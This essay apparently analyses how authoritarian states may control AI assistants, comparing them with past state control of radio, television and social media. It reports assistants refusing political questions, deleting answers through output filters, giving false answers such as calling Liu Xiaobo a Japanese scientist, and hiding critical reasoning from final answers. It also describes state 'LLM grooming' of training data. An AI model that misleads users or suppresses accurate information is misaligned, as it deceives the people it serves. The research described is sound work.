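# How authoritarian states are likely to adapt their information control to AI assistants

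## What AI assistants change for states that control information

An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections and whose government restricts criticism of those rulers. Such states have tried to manage what people hear through every mass medium, from radio to social media, and AI assistants are the latest. An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Yandex's Alice, that answers questions in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it.

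A state that dislikes the answers AI assistants give has roughly four responses. It can flood the web with text in the hope that models absorb it. It can promote domestic assistants, run by companies under its jurisdiction and content rules. It can make deals with foreign developers, or pressure them with laws and the threat of losing access to its market.

Questions about a ruler quickly reveal the difference between foreign and domestic assistants. In January 2025, journalists at two independent Russian outlets, Holod and Meduza, asked two assistants what kind of political regime Russia currently has. DeepSeek, a Chinese product, wrote a short essay saying that Russia's regime is often described as authoritarian or hybrid, with power concentrated around the president. GigaChat, which belongs to the Russian bank Sber, replied that language models have no opinions and that certain topics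 were off limits for now. Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* (2025), which prints both replies, calls the exercise "by no means scientific".

Chinese internet users have long mocked Xi Jinping by comparing him to Winnie the Pooh. When the Associated Press asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek what the bear means in China, ChatGPT explained the satire and the supposed resemblance, PBS reported. DeepSeek described the bear as a beloved cartoon character, according to *DeepSeek's AI Chatbot and ChatGPT Provide Different Responses to Sensitive Questions*.

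Foreign assistants are not reliably frank either. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on speech, asked ten commercial models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports an average refusal rate of 34% for the five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for the five freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, but produced every one requested about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. The testers were in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

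### Where a state can reach an answer

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a large body of text. A state can influence this stage without contacting the developer, because its censorship and propaganda already shape what is written in its language. Yang (2024) points out in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia. The government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike had over 27 million entries when Yang wrote, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Yang also found that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese than in English.

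Chinese censorship appears to affect language models generally through their training data. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a classifier that separates sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and reports signs of censorship bias in every model evaluated. A later study in *Nature* found Chinese state media in a widely used training dataset. Pretraining is a slow way to influence AI assistants, though, because a page published today reaches users only after a developer has collected it and trained a new model, and the developer may filter it out.

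The next stage is post-training, which sets how the model behaves, including what it refuses and what positions it takes. To control this stage, a state has to influence the people who choose the training examples, through law or a bargain. Alternatively, a government with competent engineers can do the post-training itself on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Restrictions added in post-training remain in the model when it is copied. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the political evasions of DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to smaller models that learned from it, which would not happen if the evasions were built only into the company's online service.

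Retrieval, in which an assistant searches the web while answering, matters most for recent events. When Holod asked DeepSeek how the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died, it first replied that he was alive, because its training text ended before his death in February 2024, and offered to search. The search results can determine the answer, especially in a data void, a topic with few reliable pages. A state can fill the void by publishing pages, and it can also order a domestic search engine to remove pages from its index.

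The last stage is the output filter, a separate check that blocks or deletes an answer after the model has produced it. Users of DeepSeek can see this happen. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test that asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several names appeared, but the whole text vanished when it reached the letters "Liu", for the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. A comparison of the leadership styles of Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also appeared and then vanished. A state needs power over whoever runs the service to impose such a filter, so the filter doesn't affect someone who downloads the model and runs it at home.

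Outsiders can often tell whether a refusal came from an outside filter or from post-training. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to requests to "Tell me about" a political figure. It treats identical wording under different questions as a sign of a canned message from an outside filter, and varied wording as a sign of post-training. By that test GigaChat's notice came from a filter, since Meduza's transcripts show it word for word under questions about the invasion of Ukraine, Navalny's death and the Russian regime. The filter also missed some material. GigaChat blocked a direct question about Tiananmen Square in 1989, but described the army's killing of civilians there when Meduza asked about a photograph of a man in front of tanks.

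The four responses reach different stages and demand different things of the state.

| Response | Stages it can reach | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding the corpus | Pretraining, retrieval | The means to publish in bulk; no contact with the developer |
| Domestic assistants | All four | Jurisdiction over the company, and a capable model, whether home-grown or open-weight |
| Deals with foreign developers | Mainly post-training, retrieval and output filter, in the local version | Something the developer wants, such as customers or investment |
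| Law and market access | Mainly output filter and post-training | A threat the developer believes |

Deals and legal pressure are unlikely to change pretraining, because few developers would rebuild a model from the start to please one government. They adapt the finished product instead.

### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts divides censorship into three tools (summarised in Talgatova 2026, *Information Control in Autocracies*). Fear works through punishment and the expectation of it. Friction slows, degrades or complicates access to information. Flooding buries information under noise. Roberts developed the scheme for the Chinese internet, but all three tools apply to AI assistants.

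Fear can deter people from asking an assistant sensitive questions, because the conversation leaves a record that could become evidence if tied to a name. When Meduza asked GigaChat what Xi and Winnie the Pooh have in common, the chatbot replied that the user had to log in with Sber ID to continue. Sber, the bank that makes GigaChat, may have had ordinary commercial reasons for requiring this, but the login ties the user's identity to a question about a foreign ruler. Fear may have a greater effect on companies. Talgatova cites research on Russian media firms that removed advertisements with anti-regime messages although no official had told them to. An assistant's developer can censor itself in the same way during post-training, where nobody outside the company sees what was removed.

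Most examples so far involve friction. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. After a Meduza journalist repeatedly asked GigaChat about sensitive subjects, it asked the journalist to try again in an hour. YandexGPT responded to questions about the war by referring users to Yandex's own search engine, an older medium that the state already supervises. False answers are a subtler form of friction. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) counts a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship because it makes the correct one harder to find. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Unlike a blocked page, such an answer gives readers no sign that anything is being withheld, and so no reason to look elsewhere.

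AI assistants change flooding the most. When governments flood people, human attention limits the effect, since nobody reads more than a small part of what is posted. A model in training has no such limit, so the effect depends on the state's share of the training corpus or of the search results. Corpus flooding, which researchers call "LLM grooming" when it deliberately targets models, could therefore work with pages that almost no human visits. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts expects the posts of China's paid government commenters to keep mattering because they will feed the next model's training data.

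### One answer, few companies, a stored conversation

Even a censored search engine lists its results, and the reader can see who published each one. An AI assistant gives a single answer, with no visible sign of what was left out. DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it replies, so auditors can see omissions that are usually hidden. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports few outright refusals but many cases in which critical material in the reasoning was missing from the final answer, sometimes replaced by state-aligned framing.

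Officials who want a single official line are attracted to assistants that give one answer, but an assistant that refuses to answer doesn't provide that line. In 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's Human Rights Council, publicly complained that two voice assistants would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" or "What happened in Bucha?", the town where Russian troops killed civilians. He noted that ChatGPT did answer, giving one side and then the other. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) quotes another speaker at the event, Ashmanov, as saying that "a child should have only one answer."

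Yandex's Alice has since moved in the direction Fadeyev wanted. In January 2026 the research group Policy Genome asked six assistants seven questions about Russian war narratives in three languages (Euronews 2026). Alice mostly refused to answer in English. In Russian, according to Res Publica, it endorsed the Kremlin's version in six of seven answers, including the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. Seven questions are a small sample, and the test doesn't show who decided on the change.

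AI assistants also create a new difficulty for censors because a model writes a new answer each time, whereas a deleted post stays deleted. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* notes that an assistant's operator has to anticipate text that does not exist yet, unlike a platform's operator, who deals with existing text.

The other two changes favour the state more clearly. First, a few companies supply most of the answers, which Roberts likens to the years when a handful of broadcast channels did. Second, conversations pass through those companies' servers, where they can be stored. Radio stations never learned what their listeners were wondering about, and search engines collected keywords, but an assistant receives whole questions, often with the reasons for asking. Talgatova treats this kind of knowledge as the basis of all other control, because a regime can use it to decide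 what to suppress and whom to target.

### How many people use assistants

OpenAI announced at the end of July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By early November the figure was 1.2 billion. Adam Fry, a product lead at the company, said ChatGPT's search-like queries were about a fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026), but OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, 2026).

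China has more generative AI users than any other authoritarian state. The country's internet information centre put the number at over 700 million in June 2026, more than half the population, and 76% of them use AI to answer questions (Xinhua, *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million*, 2026).

Two estimates of AI use in Russia put Yandex's assistant, Alice, well ahead of its rivals. Sostav's *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла более чем в два раза* (2026) reports Mediascope data showing that 55% of Russians over the age of 12 used an AI service at least once in September 2026, more than double the share a year before. Alice reached 48%, DeepSeek 11% and GigaChat 5%. AI services take only 1.3% of the time Russians spend online, although Mediascope leaves out the AI answers that appear inside search engines. The firm geoboost estimates weekly audiences of 30.9 million for Alice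 and 8.2 million for ChatGPT. Its director, quoted in Sostav's *Почти 50 млн россиян еженедельно пользуются нейросетями* (2026), attributes Alice's lead to Yandex building it into its search engine and browser. CNews' *Россияне доверились искусственному интеллекту* (2026) reports a communications agency's survey in which 68% of Russians said they trust AI answers in search, up from 43% in 2025.

Both countries have strong domestic technology companies, so their figures are a poor guide to states without them, where the popular assistants are more likely to be foreign.

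### What earlier media can and cannot predict

How states have controlled radio, television and social media is a decent basis for forecasting how they will control AI assistants, because the institutions are largely the same. China governs assistants as it governs platforms, through delegated censorship, in which the state sets the rules and private companies must enforce them or face punishment. Since August 2023, developers there have had to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms, keep their training data lawful, and screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to nine models and found that DeepSeek refused about 36% of them in Chinese and BaiChuan 60%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3%. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the set that predates the rules, refused 10%. The study is observational and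 cannot prove that the rules caused the gap, but the gap narrowed sharply on less sensitive questions, which is what we would expect if they did.

The targets of censorship also look familiar. Research on Chinese social media found a decade ago that censors cared most about posts that might bring people together to act. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models and found the same priority. Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people more often, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. They also refused more when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or invented country.

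The comparison with human censors has limits, because models are clumsier than trained employees working from a list. In the same study, models refused some criticism that had little power to mobilise anyone, which human censors had often let through, and the strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

A government that blocks or damages AI assistants also loses something it wants, unlike one that jams a foreign radio station. Assistants write code and translate documents, and most of what people do with them is not political. Jennifer Pan, who studies Chinese political communication at Stanford, was using DeepSeek to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall when the conversation touched on Mao. The service deleted the whole thread, including the ticket times.

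Past forecasts also give reason for caution. Pan recalls that commentators greeted social media as a "liberation technology", and that it helped people coordinate but did not bring the democracy they expected. They considered what the technology made possible but not what governments would do about it. Forecasting from governments' past behaviour avoids that mistake but can still get the pace wrong. China was blocking ChatGPT within three months of its launch in November 2022 and had binding rules for its own assistants within nine.

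## How states controlled radio and television

Radio was the first mass medium that could cross a border without anyone carrying it. Authoritarian governments worked out how to control it between the 1920s and the 1950s, and later applied many of the same methods to television. They could own or license domestic stations, influence which receivers people bought, punish people for listening to foreign stations, or jam their signals with noise. Where these methods failed, some governments tolerated foreign programmes.

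### Stations, sets and wires

Domestic stations were fairly easy to control. Two stations on one frequency interfere with each other, so nearly every state licenses broadcasters, and a powerful transmitter is hard to hide. An authoritarian government can license only its supporters, or own the stations itself. When the Nazis came to power in 1933, Germany already had a national broadcasting company, which belonged to the post office, and Joseph Goebbels's new propaganda ministry took it over.

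A government can also work through a station that looks private. In Rwanda, members of the extremist Hutu Power movement founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. The president was among its strongest backers, while the government still ran Radio Rwanda. Listeners found RTLM credible and were suspicious of the official station, according to *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014).

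Owning radio stations was of little use to a state if few people had a radio. In August 1933, less than seven months after Hitler became chancellor, Goebbels presented the Volksempfänger ("people's receiver"). The regime required every major manufacturer to produce it, according to Inventing Europe's *Keeping listeners 'close to home'?*. The set cost 76 Reichsmarks, about two weeks' average pay, and buyers could pay in instalments. It was still expensive for poorer households, according to German History Intersections' *Radio*. A 35-mark model followed in 1938. Germany had about 16 million fee-paying listeners by 1943, according to Museum Berlin-Karlshorst's *Volksempfänger, Deutsches Reich, nach 1933*.

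The Volksempfänger's design also steered listeners towards German stations. Most models picked up weak signals poorly and had no shortwave band, which foreign broadcasters used to reach distant listeners. Some dials named only German stations and, after 1938, Austrian ones, while others showed only numbers. Inventing Europe notes that the set could still receive foreign stations. An owner with an outdoor aerial could often hear the BBC after dark. Many people bought the set despite its limits because it was cheap.

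East Germany later sold a stricter device, the Kolibri, a small radio from the mid-1950s that received only two stations, both tuned in advance. East Germans called it the pensioners' radio. Customers could buy better sets in the shops, so the Kolibri sold poorly and the factory stopped making it.

Wired radio gave the Soviet Union more complete control over what people heard. A local exchange received the state programme, amplified it and sent it along wires to loudspeakers in flats, farms and factories. The usual speaker had a volume knob but no tuner, so its owner could not switch to another programme. A speaker also cost much less than a receiver. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the authorities ordered citizens to hand in their ordinary sets, but the wired speakers went on working. Wired speakers outnumbered ordinary receivers well into the 1950s.

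China had few radios in the 1950s, so it used "radio receptionists" in schools, army units and factories to organise group listening and write down the news for others to read.

Wired radio became less dominant as Soviet industry began making millions of ordinary receivers. Many had shortwave bands because the country was too large to cover easily any other way, but shortwave also let listeners hear the BBC and Voice of America. Soviet manufacturers left out some of the bands that foreign stations used, but hobbyists modified their sets to add them.

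### Punishing listeners and jamming signals

Nazi Germany relied heavily on fear to stop people listening to foreign radio. From 1933 the Gestapo could send people to a concentration camp for listening to Radio Moscow. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, a regulation banned listening to all foreign stations, including those of neutral and friendly countries. The courts treated listeners unevenly. A first offender reported by neighbours for listening to foreign jazz or comedy might get a warning, while passing on demoralising news could bring prison or death.

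The police could not hear what people played quietly at home, so they depended on informers. In 1941 the party sent its local wardens from door to door to attach warning tags to radio sets, which caused widespread discontent, according to the regime's own secret reports. Germans continued to listen to foreign stations. An American who travelled around the country in 1939 and 1940 guessed that 60% of them did, though nobody could have measured it.

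Jamming targets the signal instead of the listener. A jammer transmits noise on the foreign station's frequency, strong enough that a receiver picks up little else. When the Nazis tried jamming Radio Moscow before the war, they also interfered with their own main long-range station, Deutschlandsender.

The Soviet Union jammed foreign radio on a far larger scale. It began jamming Voice of America in 1948, about a year after the station started broadcasting in Russian. It jammed Radio Liberty, which the United States set up to broadcast to Soviet citizens, from the station's first days in 1953 until 1988. Soviet engineers used two kinds of jammer. Local transmitters covered a city and its surroundings well but did not reach much further. Long-distance transmitters bounced noise off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and could cover whole regions.

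Both kinds of jamming let some broadcasts through. People in the countryside were often out of range of the local jammers. The long-distance jammers failed around dusk, because the ionosphere stops reflecting high frequencies when it darkens. Night reached the jammers in the east first, while signals from stations in the west were still getting through. Foreign broadcasters also repeated each programme on several frequencies, so the Soviet Union had to jam all of them. By Western estimates, it spent more on jamming than the broadcasters spent on their programmes.

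The Soviet government also treated jamming as a diplomatic tool. It stopped jamming Voice of America and the BBC in 1963, resumed when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, stopped again in 1973 as relations with the West improved, and resumed in 1980 when the Solidarity movement rose in Poland. It stopped permanently in 1987 and 1988. It had the equipment throughout, so these changes reflected how threatened it felt.

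### What broadcasts did to their audiences

Whether a government needed these controls depends on how broadcasts affect people. People choose programmes that suit the views they already have, so comparing listeners with non-listeners doesn't isolate that effect. Researchers have instead looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who can receive a station. For example, a ridge between a transmitter and a village can cut off reception regardless of the villagers' politics.

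In Germany, radio's effect on Nazi support reversed when control of the radio changed. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with better and worse access to radio. After the democratic Weimar government introduced political news that favoured it, Nazi support grew more slowly where people had better access. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and pro-Nazi radio programmes then raised the Nazi vote in the election on 5 March.

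Under the Nazi dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews. Its effect was strongest where antisemitism had deep historical roots, and it backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak.

The design can show that access to radio made a difference between otherwise similar places, but not how much of the Nazis' national support came from radio, because the wider campaign reached all of Germany. The March 1933 vote also took place amid violence against the opposition, so its results do not reflect persuasion alone.

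At the time of Russia's parliamentary election in December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. It had taken over an educational channel's frequency, so which areas could receive it was partly an accident of that channel's network. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, found that access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and reduced turnout by 3.8 points.

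These effects are large, but NTV, owned by the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, favoured the government's rivals. The study therefore measures the effect of a hostile channel during a competitive election. We cannot infer from it what effect accurate news would have had, or what effect NTV would have had in a country without real elections.

Vladimir Putin's government took control of the television channel NTV in April 2001 through the state-controlled company Gazprom, about sixteen months after the December 1999 parliamentary election. Some of NTV's journalists moved to another channel, TV-6, which went off the air in January 2002.

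Radio contributed to the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which Hutu extremists led the killing of at least half a million Tutsis. Broadcasters on the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made it clear that the government would not punish killers. Yanagizawa-Drott used the positions of RTLM's two transmitters and detailed terrain maps to calculate which villages could receive the station. He compared villages within the same district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so that the remaining differences in reception came mainly from hills blocking the signal. He measured violence by the number of people whom local courts prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages.

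A rise of one standard deviation in RTLM radio coverage, roughly the typical difference between villages, was associated with 12–13% more participation in the Rwandan genocide. This implies RTLM was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. RTLM also affected people who could not hear it. About 16,000 militia members took part because of broadcasts that reached neighbouring villages, compared with 6,000 because of broadcasts in their own. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that this happened because the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

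The estimate describes the effect of being within range of the broadcasts, because no data exist on who listened and only about a third of households owned a radio. Court records are also an imperfect count of the killers. The political scientist Scott Straus argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) accepts that the statistical estimate cannot refute this. The army and the militias were already organising the killing, and comparing villages cannot show what RTLM would have achieved without them.

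### West German television in East Germany

In East Germany, foreign broadcasts seem to have made people more content with the regime. Most of the country could receive West German television, which was far more popular than the domestic channels. Most of the Dresden district, in the south-east, could not, because it was too far from the transmitters or behind hills.

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) uses a once-secret survey of 3,564 people in East Germany, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district, 64% said they never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other seven districts surveyed.

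People who watched and people who didn't were almost equally supportive of the regime. That comparison is misleading, however, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared whole areas. They took the difference in support between the districts with reception and Dresden, and divided it by the difference in the share of people who watched:

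effect of watching = (support with reception − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching with reception − share watching in Dresden)

The division is necessary because some people in Dresden managed to watch anyway and a few people elsewhere never did. It gives the effect on people whose viewing depended on whether they had a signal, who were about 62% of the sample.

Watching Western television raised East Germans' agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by 0.15 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, depending on the question and the method, an average increase of 11–15%. It also raised their satisfaction with their leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller concluded that East Germans watched mainly to escape for an evening, and that this made life under the regime easier to bear. They found weaker evidence for another explanation,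 that reports of Western crime and unemployment put viewers off the West.

All of this assumes that Dresden was otherwise like the rest of the country. It was close to the other districts on consumer spending, housing, health care and the results of the fairly free elections of 1946. Few people could have moved to get a better signal, since East Germans moved to another county on average once in 64 years. An earlier survey, from 1984, gave similar results. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception also had more applications to leave the country, about 6 per thousand residents a year against 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception.

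Still, the study covers only young people, and it cannot separate the effect of Western news from that of Western entertainment, because every area with a signal received both. The regime also collapsed within a year, despite slightly higher support among these young people.

Later researchers asked whether Western television helped to bring about that collapse. Kern argued that it did not, in an article summarised in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). He then studied 2,734 local protests from September 1989 to March 1990 with Charles Crabtree and David Darmofal. As they explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), counties with and without Western television were equally likely to see protests. This comparison could miss an effect that spread to counties without Western television, for instance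 if viewers phoned relatives in Dresden, although the result held when they allowed for protest spreading between neighbouring counties. Buhl (1990) argued that years of Western news had prepared East Germans for change, and that the news did not set off the revolution but accelerated it once it had begun.

Other evidence suggests that foreign television did hurt the regime at a critical moment. As thousands of East Germans fled to the West in the summer and autumn of 1989, state television censored the story. *Sometimes less is more* (Gläßel and Paula, 2020) compared weekly surveys of approval for state television with the contents of West German news. Viewers who could detect state television's falsehoods from Western reports disapproved of the censorship. This is compatible with Kern and Hainmueller's result, since their survey came from a calmer period.

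The effects of Western television also outlasted East Germany. Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2024) found in *Media content's role in the making of a democrat* that areas that had received it gave fewer votes to extremist parties in the decade after reunification and had higher turnout. In *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany*, Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka (2026) estimate that access reduced murder and arson attacks on foreigners by 1.9 per 100,000 residents in the early 1990s, when the average county had 1.7. The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate relies on press reports and only 25 counties, in two clusters, had no signal.

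### Which states replaced, blocked or tolerated

The East German leadership first tried to block Western television. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, party youth squads tore down hundreds of rooftop aerials that pointed west. The campaign was so unpopular that the party soon dropped it, and from 1973 it tolerated people watching Western channels. In December 1982 it tried to compete by showing more entertainment and sport on its own channels, but viewers did not switch back.

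By the late 1980s citizens were demanding better reception. Residents of the town of Weissenberg had put up an illegal satellite dish, and the mayor and local party officials begged the authorities to let it stay. They reported that people had become "much more content" and that everyone who had applied to leave the country had withdrawn their application. After reports like this, the Politburo legalised almost all private dishes in August 1988. Kern and Hainmueller found these documents in the archives, and the officials' conclusion matches the survey's findings.

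| State | Main response | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Replaced foreign radio with state stations and cheap sets, then banned foreign listening | Under seven months to the cheap set; more than six years to the full ban |
| Soviet Union | Replaced with wired radio, later jammed | About a year from the first Voice of America programmes in Russian to jamming, which then lasted, with pauses, about 40 years |
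| East Germany | Tried to block, then tolerated | Almost nine years from the start of West German television to the aerial campaign; twelve more to tolerance |
| Russia under Putin | Took over the independent channel | About sixteen months after the election |

States moved fastest when the companies or equipment they wanted to control were inside their own borders. Foreign signals took longer and cost more to control, and governments often tightened restrictions when they felt threatened, as in 1939, 1961 and 1968. East Germany eventually tolerated foreign television because its people spoke the broadcaster's language, liked the programmes and resented attempts to stop them watching. Four cases, two of them German, cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a state will first try to supply its own version if it can make one that people want.

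### What has a counterpart for AI assistants

States can license AI assistants almost as they licensed broadcasters. China's security assessment for new assistants works like a broadcasting licence. A state can also take over an assistant's developer, as Gazprom took over the television channel NTV. However, NTV kept its broadcast reach when its owner changed, whereas engineers can leave a software company and take their knowledge with them.

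The closest equivalent to the Volksempfänger is an assistant that comes free with a phone, browser or search engine, as Yandex's Alice does. As with the cheap radio, the state doesn't have to make the alternatives impossible to reach if the approved product is good enough that most people never look for them. The Kolibri shows the risk of making the limits too obvious.

Wired radio, which carried only what the state put into it, has only a partial counterpart in AI assistants. A state can block foreign assistants and make a domestic one search only approved pages, but the domestic assistant's model has usually learned from text from all over the world.

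Blocking a foreign assistant is easier than jamming a foreign station. Censors can block a website where the national network connects to the rest of the world, whereas jamming means covering each city with noise. Users of a foreign assistant also need an account and sometimes have to pay, which gives the state more ways to interfere. Open-weight models are the main gap in this control, because a user who has downloaded one can run it offline.

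Punishing users is also easier than punishing radio listeners was, at least on domestic assistants. The Gestapo needed neighbours to report what they overheard on the radio, whereas a domestic company already has the user's conversations. Conversations with a foreign assistant are harder for the state to obtain, so it would still have to rely on informers, seized phones or network records.

Broadcasting has no close counterpart to corpus flooding, in which a government may be able to change a foreign assistant's answers without the developer's consent by publishing enough text. The Soviet Union could jam the BBC but could not change what its newsreaders said.

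Tolerating foreign AI assistants may be safer for an authoritarian state than tolerating Western television was for East Germany. East Germans saw Western news because it was on the same channels as the films. People who use an assistant for homework or translation learn little about politics unless they ask, and Yuyu Chen and David Yang's experiment with uncensored internet access in China suggests that many won't ask without encouragement. A crisis would change that, as it did in 1989, by giving people who suspect their government is lying a reason to ask a foreign assistant and compare its answer with the official one.

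## How states adapted to the internet and social media

Like shortwave radio, the internet brought foreign news across borders, but it also let ordinary people publish to one another. China and Russia have both responded by trying to move their citizens onto domestic platforms. China began restricting the internet while access was still spreading. AidData's *Innovators and Emulators* points out that this gave it time to develop its tools and set people's expectations of what they could say online. Russia, however, left its internet fairly open until 2012 and has since been taking away services that people already used.

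### China's sequence

China began by blocking foreign sites with the Great Firewall, a set of filters on the links between Chinese networks and the rest of the world. In its first decade, the firewall mostly stopped people in mainland China from opening foreign news and dissident sites. In 2009, after deadly ethnic riots in the city of Urumqi, China also blocked Facebook and Twitter.

Chinese companies soon offered replacements. Sina launched Weibo, a service much like Twitter, in August 2009, a few weeks after the riots. Baidu in search and Tencent in messaging also grew with little foreign competition. The online magazine Domino Theory cites a researcher, Negro, who argues that the government wanted from the start to protect Chinese companies in this way.

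These companies do most of the censoring. Since 2000, Chinese rules have held internet companies responsible for what their users publish, so they keep lists of forbidden words, employ people to review posts and follow official instructions about particular events. Fanfou, a Chinese imitation of Twitter, went offline in July 2009 while its users were discussing the riots. It stayed offline for more than a year, and Weibo took its market. A 2017 cybersecurity law tightened companies' censorship duties and required them to register users under their real names and keep data in China. According to Freedom House, an American organisation that rates internet freedom, domestic companies complied at once, faced penalties or closed.

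Because companies decide for themselves how to obey, they censor to different degrees. ProMarket's *Why the Chinese Government Needs a Little Bit of Dissent* (2020) describes a study of every keyword that three live-streaming platforms blacklisted between May 2015 and September 2017. The researcher measured how many words each platform added after 30 unexpected events, and how quickly. On average, the larger platforms censored more than the smaller one. Three platforms are too few to establish that size affects censorship, but if it has the same effect on AI developers, the few companies behind China's main assistants have more reason than small ones to be strict.

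The last part of China's system is mass posting by officials, who write on social media as if they were ordinary users.

### What censors delete and what officials post

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied Chinese censorship by collecting posts from nearly 1,400 sites before censors reached them and checking later which ones had been removed. They reported in 2013 that censors left up a great deal of harsh criticism but removed posts about events that might bring a crowd together, whether those posts attacked the government or praised it. A year later they submitted their own posts to 100 sites and got the same result. Criticism can be useful to the central government because it shows which local officials are causing trouble.

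Later studies reviewed by Talgatova found that censors also remove some criticism that has nothing to do with organising. They remove complaints about the government's performance less often than challenges to the Communist Party's right to rule.

Chinese people had long suspected that the government paid commenters 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) a post, and called them the "50c party". Most journalists and scholars believed these commenters argued with the government's critics. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. The emails included reports from workers listing the posts they had written. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts from the emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*.

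Most of the posts praised China, the revolution's history or other symbols of the regime, and almost none argued with anyone. The writers coordinated their timing, and the researchers concluded that they aimed to change the subject when people might otherwise organise. The researchers also found that the 50-cent rumour was wrong. Extrapolating from the district to the whole country, they estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

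That total is less certain than the findings about content because it rests on emails from one district. The researchers checked their method by surveying people the method had identified as government commenters. A state-owned newspaper responded to an early draft with an editorial that the researchers read as a rare admission that the operation exists.

None of this evidence measures whether the posts changed what readers thought or did. *Controlling China's Digital Ecosystem* (Pan, 2022) explains that leaders who do not hold competitive elections need other ways to learn what people think, and fabricated posts make social media less useful for this. In 2019 the government introduced penalties for local governments that fake views and likes. It has also put more effort into openly official accounts. By 2020 there were 25,313 of them on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and they produced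 over 40% of its trending videos in one three-month period. Much of what they post is light entertainment and local tourism, which builds an audience that officials can then reach in a crisis.

Distraction should work less well on AI assistants, because the user's question sets the subject. Many cheerful posts about the revolution will not stop someone from asking what happened in 1989. A state that wants to change the answer has to publish text about the sensitive topic itself, which the Chinese government's commenters avoided doing in this period.

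### Who owns the platform

Few other governments delete posts as selectively as China does. Pan argued in a 2017 article, and again in 2022, that this is because the balance between domestic and foreign companies in a country's market determines which kinds of censorship its government can use.

In China, people post on domestic platforms, so the government can get particular posts removed quickly and reliably. In most other countries, people post on platforms owned by foreign companies such as Meta and Google. A government there has to ask the company to remove a post, and the company may take days or weeks to reply, or refuse. That is too slow during a protest, so the government falls back on blunt measures such as blocking the whole platform or shutting down the internet.

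Blunt measures such as blocking an app are much more visible than deleting posts. People rarely notice a missing post, but millions notice when an app stops working, and some of them wonder what the government is hiding. Blocking also annoys people who had no interest in protest, because they can no longer use the platform for ordinary things.

In April 2018, Russia's communications regulator tried to block the messaging app Telegram by blocking millions of internet addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, whose servers Telegram was using. Unrelated shops and services stopped working, while Telegram remained available to most users. Russia lifted the block in June 2020.

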